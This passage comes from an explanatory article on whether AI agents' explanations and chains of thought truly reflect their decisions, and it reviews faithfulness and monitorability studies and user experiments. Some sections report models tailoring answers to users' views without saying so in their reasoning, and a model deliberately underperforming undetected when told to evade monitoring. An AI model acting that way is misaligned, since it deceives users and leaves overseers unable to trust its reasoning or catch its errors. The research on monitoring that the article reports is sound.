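Without the tree, GPT-4 assumed that the agent was doing what rescuers normally do, and the recordings didn't correct this. The path through the tree did, because an exploring agent's path consisted mostly of tests for unexplored rooms. The path helped less with details, and GPT-4 named the exploring agent's exact goal in only 35% of these cases.

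The paths also greatly reduced the number of invented facts. The recordings sometimes led to more invented facts than giving GPT-4 no data on the agent's behaviour, apparently because its explanations were more cautious when it had less information. In a separate study, 29 participants couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts, so designers can't rely on users to catch them.

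Given a log of trips by the delivery robot that avoids striped barriers, a language model might well write, wrongly, that the robot avoids the bridge when it is closed, because a barrier usually means closure. A decision tree that tested for stripes would identify them as the real trigger. But the tree is still a surrogate model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not describe the agent's actual decision process.

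Grounding also helped with look-ahead agents, where language models' answers were more consistent with the search tree if ordinary code had checked it first.

Another weakness is that a language model can simply restate the action as if it were a reason. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) addresses this by training a model to explain decisions that are left out of its prompt. The explanation then has to come from the situation, though it could still point to the right action for the wrong reason.

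### When the language model is the agent

A language-model agent acts by writing commands, for example to search the web, edit a file or steer a robot. Before each command it usually writes some reasoning, called a chain of thought. If someone later asks why it did A, it writes a new answer, which can't have caused the action because it came afterwards.

The earlier reasoning could have caused the command, since the network takes that text as input when it produces the command. But the input also includes the instructions, the results of earlier commands and any messages. Any of these can affect the command directly, and can also affect the reasoning without being mentioned in it.

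We therefore have two links to test, one from the information to the reasoning and one from the reasoning to the action. Suppose a language model controls the delivery robot. It has a weather report that warns of ice on the bridge, and a note from a dispatcher who prefers the road. It writes that the bridge may be icy, then takes the road. Because language models choose their words partly at random, we run each version of the test 100 times.

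| What we change | Trips by road |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 |
| Remove the ice warning and let it reason again | 93 |
| Remove the dispatcher's note and let it reason again | 15 |
| Keep both, but replace its reasoning with an argument for the bridge | 10 |

In this invented case, the last row shows that the action depends on the written reasoning. The second and third rows show that the ice hardly matters and the note does. The note led the model to write an argument for the road that was about ice. So "because of the ice" is the wrong answer to "Why the road rather than the bridge?", even though the written reasoning did produce the action.

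### Changing the hints

Researchers usually test the first link by adding a hint and, when the answer follows the hint, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, ran a larger test in August 2026 with 15 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They asked about matters on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of the user's own views. This evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. They then measured how often the answer agreed with the user's views although the reasoning never stated a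 decision to tailor it:

$$\text{unstated following} = \text{following} \times (1 - \text{share that state it})$$

For example, if half of the answers follow the user's views and the reasoning mentions this in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the user's views with no mention of it in the reasoning.

Unstated following was higher for all 15 models when the evidence came from a tool. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for Gemma 4-E4B to 21 for Qwen 3.5-27B. The decision was also less likely to appear in the reasoning when the model had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails, than when it had a summary.

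Instructing the models to say how each source shaped the answer narrowed the gap between the user's message and the tool for seven models. For four of these, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed evidence in the user's message without saying so, which is no improvement. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning had little effect.

These results raise a concern about agents, because much of what an agent reads comes from tools. But the researchers tested opinions rather than actions, and they wrote the tool calls themselves. They also note that their measure doesn't test whether the reasoning caused the answer.

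Another result suggests that networks make part of the decision before they write out their reasoning. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes on networks' internal activity from before any reasoning was written. The probes predicted whether a network would use a hint as accurately as a language model that had read the full reasoning. This doesn't prove that the activity the probes detected caused the choice.

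### Changing the reasoning

To test the second link, researchers keep the information the same and alter the reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. From time to time, it received a message that a file's lock had changed. The message didn't include the new state, so the agent had to work out from the history whether the file was now locked.

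Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule. With reasoning, 1.4% to 2.3% did, depending on how much of its earlier text the model could still read. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

The content of the reasoning mattered. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length or with reasoning from a different history. When they inserted reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, the agent acted on that reasoning, even though it contradicted the agent's own history.

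In this task, written reasoning can faithfully explain even mistakes. In one experiment, a file had just become locked, and Qwen3-8B moved it anyway in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, its reasoning had led to the false conclusion that the file was unlocked, which was the real reason for the move.

The dependence isn't always this strong. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment, also from October, that combined the prompt from one decision with most of the reasoning from another in which the agent had acted differently. Across 396 such pairs, the agent's preferred action matched the transplanted reasoning 68.9% of the time. In control pairs, where the agent had taken the same action in both decisions, the figure was 98.5%.

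Given only the first tenth of the transplanted reasoning, the agent chose the action that went with it with an average probability of about 0.6 or more, compared with 0.67 when given the first nine tenths. Much of what the agent wrote after the opening may therefore have made little difference to its choice. But transplanted text may fit its new prompt badly, so an agent that ignores it might still have relied on its own reasoning.

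The final decision in a chain of thought can also be a more reliable guide to the agent's action than the argument for it. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. An agent that writes "I will take the road" will probably take it, whether or not the preceding sentences support that choice. The measured rate of mismatch between statement and action varied about tenfold depending on how the researchers extracted the decision from the text, so such rates are hard to compare across studies.

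### Does the task need the reasoning?

The evidence for and against written reasoning as an explanation is easier to reconcile if we ask whether the model needed it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, distinguishes tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to do so. If the model has to write out its reasoning, the text must contain at least some of the work that leads to the action. Otherwise, the model could reach the same action without the text, which may therefore leave out what led to it.

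The file task is close to the first case, at least for small models, and the opinion questions are closer to the second. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also treats difficulty as the deciding factor. It plants errors in the reasoning and checks whether they carry through to what the model writes next.

A current model can compare 9 minutes with 11 without writing anything down, so its stated reasons are least dependable for simple questions like "Why the road rather than the bridge?", which people might expect it to answer well.

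OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a model's reasoning reveals far more than its actions and outputs alone, and that longer reasoning is more informative. Gema and colleagues found a much smaller benefit when GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether an answer was tailored to the user's views. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, seeing the reasoning raised Luna's score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the evidence was in the user's message, and had no clear effect when the evidence came from a tool. The two studies used different tasks, so both findings can be right.

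As models improve, fewer tasks need written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and says its concerns so far rest largely on tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors.

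A likely explanation for the decline is that Astra needs written reasoning less. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any written reasoning "is greatly expanded". Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, because the card reports lower monitorability for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Davies and Bearman also report that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning is still legible and informative.

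Text is monitorable if it helps someone notice misbehaviour, which is an easier standard to meet than explaining why the model did A rather than B. Explaining that choice requires changing the stated reason, running the agent again and seeing whether it switches to B. A user can often change the reason by editing the information the agent receives. Replacing the reasoning itself requires access to the raw text, which Davies and Bearman say developers may be reluctant to give because competitors could use it to train their own models.

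## Do people understand or judge an agent better after such answers?

People may misread a faithful answer or learn nothing they can use from it. Researchers can find this out only by testing explanations on people. Work on explainable reinforcement learning routinely skips this step, according to *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025).

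### What the experiments measure

Researchers who do run such tests measure quite different things. The table shows what they might ask about the delivery robot.

| Measure | Typical question | Why a good result may not mean understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these two answers do you prefer? | People may like an answer because it is short or has a video |
| Trust | Do you trust the robot? | A convincing answer can raise trust in a bad robot |
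| Felt understanding or satisfaction | Do you understand why it took the road? | People can feel sure and be wrong |
| Prediction | Which way will it go next? | Someone who has only ever seen it take the road can guess "the road" |
| Detecting a bad choice | Was the road the best choice? | If the robot is always right, "yes" is always correct |

Only the last two measures have right answers. Gyevnar and Towers recommend more measures like these, which test what people can do after an explanation, with ratings as a complement. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested whether 70 people could recognise what had caused an agent's failures. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) uses a measure that matters more to developers.

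### When is more trust an improvement?

Suppose the delivery robot takes the road every day because of the striped barrier, but on four days out of ten the bridge is open and quicker. An explanation that persuades a doubtful person to approve all ten trips raises their trust but leaves them wrong about four. A better explanation would lead them to approve six trips and object to the other four. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if their experiment includes bad choices as well as good ones.

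*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* did this with 99 people and a robot crossing a building. Each person received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, that defined the priorities they were supposed to have. In half of the scenarios, the robot's plan was the cheapest at those prices. In the other half, the researchers had computed the plan from different priorities. Everyone saw the plan on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. About half of the participants also saw one to three alternative plans, with the trade-offs that led the robot to reject them. Everyone had to judge whether the robot's plan was the best one available.

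The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8. The table converts the study's regression results into the chance that a typical person answers a typical question correctly.

| What people saw | Robot's plan was the best | A better plan existed |
|---|---|---|
| The plan and its figures | 68% | 44% |
| The same, plus alternatives and trade-offs | 89% | 75% |

Without explanations, people accepted 68% of the best plans and 56% of the others, so their approval depended very little on whether a plan was the best. With explanations, they accepted 89% of the best plans and 25% of the others. Their confidence also rose, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. People made more mistakes when a better plan existed, but were about as confident as when none did.

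The explanations gave participants much of what they needed to judge the robot's plan. If one of the alternatives costs less at your own prices, you know that the robot's plan isn't the best, even if you don't understand the robot's priorities. The participants had also passed a test on calculating such costs. But someone who has to approve a robot's plan needs to be able to judge it in this way, and this experiment shows more directly than any other in this section that contrastive answers can provide that ability.

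### Trust and felt understanding

Winikoff tested explanations from goal-plan trees, using descriptions of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third got none. Each person saw three scenarios for each system and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Winikoff excluded 57 of the 161 respondents for failing attention checks or giving inconsistent trust ratings, leaving 104.

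| Median trust | Contrastive answer | No answer | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

In the study, contrastive answers led to significantly more trust than full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from giving no answer.

At the end, all participants compared both versions of the answer for all six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two, and had no clear preference in the other two. In the two scenarios where people preferred full answers, participants who had received full answers were less likely to believe that the system had done the right thing than participants who had received no explanations.

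Participants felt they understood more after contrastive answers than after full ones in only one of the six scenarios (p = 0.04). If the type of answer made no difference, six independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

Winikoff describes both systems as trustworthy and therefore counts higher trust as a benefit. But the experiment did not include a faulty robot, so contrastive answers might raise trust in a faulty system just as much.

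Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate how well they understood seven kinds of explanation for a robot's routes on three grid maps, and how much they trusted each explanation to be correct. Both ratings were higher when the explanation added "because it leads to the shortest route" than when it only stated the move. Adding that a move "leads to the most flexible future route" raised ratings of understanding but hardly affected trust.

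The most elaborate version covered only the critical junctions and explained why the robot chose each direction "instead of other directions". Contrary to the researchers' expectations, it didn't increase understanding, though people got through it much faster than a plain list of every move. Leaving out the less important moves seems to have been the problem. When people chose between plain lists of all the moves and of only the critical ones, 58% preferred the full list and 26% the short one. The robot really did choose all its routes to be short, so the study couldn't show whether people would also have trusted a false reason.

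In the second user study by Krarup and colleagues, twenty volunteers questioned the warehouse plan until they were satisfied or no longer found the system useful. Ten saw the original and hypothetical plans with the differences shown in colour and the costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the same plans without these aids. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with the aids and 3 without them.

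Both groups received the alternative plan, so the result supports the display but doesn't show that answering with an alternative helps. The researchers report a p-value of about one in ten million. That matches their test statistic only if they treated every rating as independent, even though each person gave several. They didn't test whether anyone understood the plan better.

### Predicting what the agent will do

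Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people, in four groups of 30. Participants watched five clips of an agent playing StarCraft II, and those in the explanation groups could ask "why?" or "why not?" about its actions. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

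| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| List of relevant quantities | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People did significantly better with the basic causal chain than with the list or no explanation, but the more detailed version brought no significant improvement. The gain from the basic chain is modest but useful. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", people averaged 68% correct predictions with the basic chain and 53% without explanations.

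The causal chains improved people's predictions, but people's ratings of how well they understood didn't differ significantly between these groups. Trust didn't rise significantly either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not be a trustworthy player, in which case people were right not to trust it more.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars, which show the separate parts of each action's score. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken a course in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas each turn. They predicted its target before each of 14 decisions, then saw its choice with a saliency map, reward bars, both or neither.

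At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both explanations did significantly better than those who had seen neither. Across all four groups, seeing reward bars made a significant difference (p = 0.01), but the evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.09).

The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent, which predicted large penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned these scores while it was still trying random actions, some of which hit its own side. After training, it apparently never attacked a friendly unit unless it had no other option. Only eight participants noticed the exaggerated penalties. All eight had seen the bars, but most people who saw them missed the fault.

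Better descriptions of the agent didn't lead to better predictions of its actions. None of the groups improved over the 14 decisions. In three decisions, people who saw both explanations predicted worst and those who saw neither predicted best. One person who saw neither correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some who saw both tried to consider everything they had seen. In two other decisions, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than chance.

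Prediction may also be easier when the explanation covers what several agents will do together. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people saw a map of a rescue mission with four agents and four tasks. They predicted more accurately when the explanation included task dependencies and uncertain events than when it described each agent separately. They also rated the more complete explanation higher, though it was more complex.

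### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Amitai and colleagues found the clearest conflict between what people like and what helps them. Participants had to work out whether each of three simulated drivers prioritized changing lanes, going fast or keeping to the right. Some people saw videos of the chosen action and the alternative, some saw reward bars, and some saw both. In the first study, a fourth group saw clips of the driver without an explanation. The table gives the average share of correct answers and satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

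| Explanation | Correct, first study (115 people) | Correct, second study (49 people) | Satisfaction, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | Not tested | 5.4 |
| Videos of both outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 | 4.9 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 | 5.06 |
| Videos and bars | 0.64 | 0.63 | 5.29 |

The combination worked best in both studies, but satisfaction didn't differ significantly. People who got no explanation were, if anything, the most satisfied, although they had learned the least.

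In the second study, everyone tried all three types of explanation and then ranked them. The videos alone came first for 57% of people, and the combination came last for 53%. One participant called it "too confusing for me". If the researchers had asked only which explanation people preferred, they would have dropped the one that helped most. (The combination always came last in the second study, so practice may have raised its score there. In the first study, each person saw only one type.)

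### Answers about the wrong alternative

One explanation for weak results is that the answer concerns a foil the participant never had in mind. In most of these experiments, participants didn't state a foil. Amitai and colleagues used the agent's second-best action as the foil. Winikoff's program assumed a foil for each contrastive answer, and Winikoff suspects that people preferred the full answer in the pancake-flipping example because the assumed foil wasn't the one they had in mind.

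This is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. Testing it would require asking people what they had expected, then giving some of them an answer about that alternative and others an answer about a different one. The trade-off study also shows that an alternative the person didn't expect can be useful. Its program chose the alternatives itself, and they helped because they could change the person's judgment of the plan.

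Another option is to let people look for the cases they care about. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested a tool that finds video clips of an agent matching a description. Participants had to work out what triggered a change in the agent's behaviour. Five of the eight participants who used the tool thought of the right trigger at some point, and four of those five confirmed it by searching for more examples. Six of the eight adjusted their confidence in a way that their findings justified.

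In the comparison group, where a program chose the clips, four of the five people guessed the trigger after two videos, compared with two of the eight who used the search tool. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the tool seems to have been more useful for checking an idea than for coming up with one.

### Answers that are too long

Winikoff also suspects that full answers lowered trust and confidence because they were too long or complex. Anderson and colleagues' results fit this idea. Participants had 8 minutes for most decisions, and those who saw both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Using both explanations also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. The journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), reports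 that the combination was disproportionately demanding.

But length alone can't explain the results. In Winikoff's own study, people who read full answers were no more likely to find the level of detail wrong than people who read contrastive ones. Amitai and colleagues' most successful explanation contained the most information, and most of Chen and colleagues' participants preferred the longer list of moves.

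The extra information has to help with the task, and people need time to use it. Winikoff cites a study of a health-support program for children with diabetes, in which explanations made people less likely to follow the program's advice. The researchers thought this might be because the explanations repeated what people already knew. Similarly, for four of the 14 decisions in Anderson and colleagues' study, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly, so most people had little need for an explanation. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand.

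Time matters most when a person and an agent work together. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people who received no explanations during a fast-paced task did about half a standard deviation better than those who did, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The researchers suspect that explanations interrupted the collaboration, since people didn't report a higher mental load. People who heard spoken explanations improved fastest but ended up no better than those who received none.

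### Do some kinds of agent give more useful answers?

The experiments differ too much to rank the agents by these results. In the trade-off study, people knew what they wanted and had to judge a plan, whereas Amitai and colleagues asked people to infer an agent's preferences. The comparison groups also differed. Krarup and colleagues' comparison group already had the alternative plan, Madumal and colleagues' group had no explanation, and Winikoff's main comparison was with a longer answer. Differences in effect size between studies may therefore reflect the task or the comparison rather than the agent.

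Comparisons on the same task are more reliable, and in these, saliency maps have done poorly with non-experts. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that maps highlighting objects were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting a Pac-Man agent's behaviour. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people which of four goals an agent was pursuing. People shown maps made by the SARFA method consistently mistook one goal for another.

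SARFA's saliency maps helped strong chess players solve puzzles. But to identify an agent's goal, people have to work out why the highlighted objects matter to the agent, and the maps don't show that.

People may identify an agent's goal correctly without understanding much about the agent. One of the four goals was to lose a life, and people recognised it just from seeing that the agent expected negative rewards. They also chose "survival" 144 times out of 400 and the least popular goal only 59 times, which suggests that many guessed what a sensible player would want. Guessing this way would mislead someone asking about the robot that avoids striped barriers, because they would expect it to take the open bridge.
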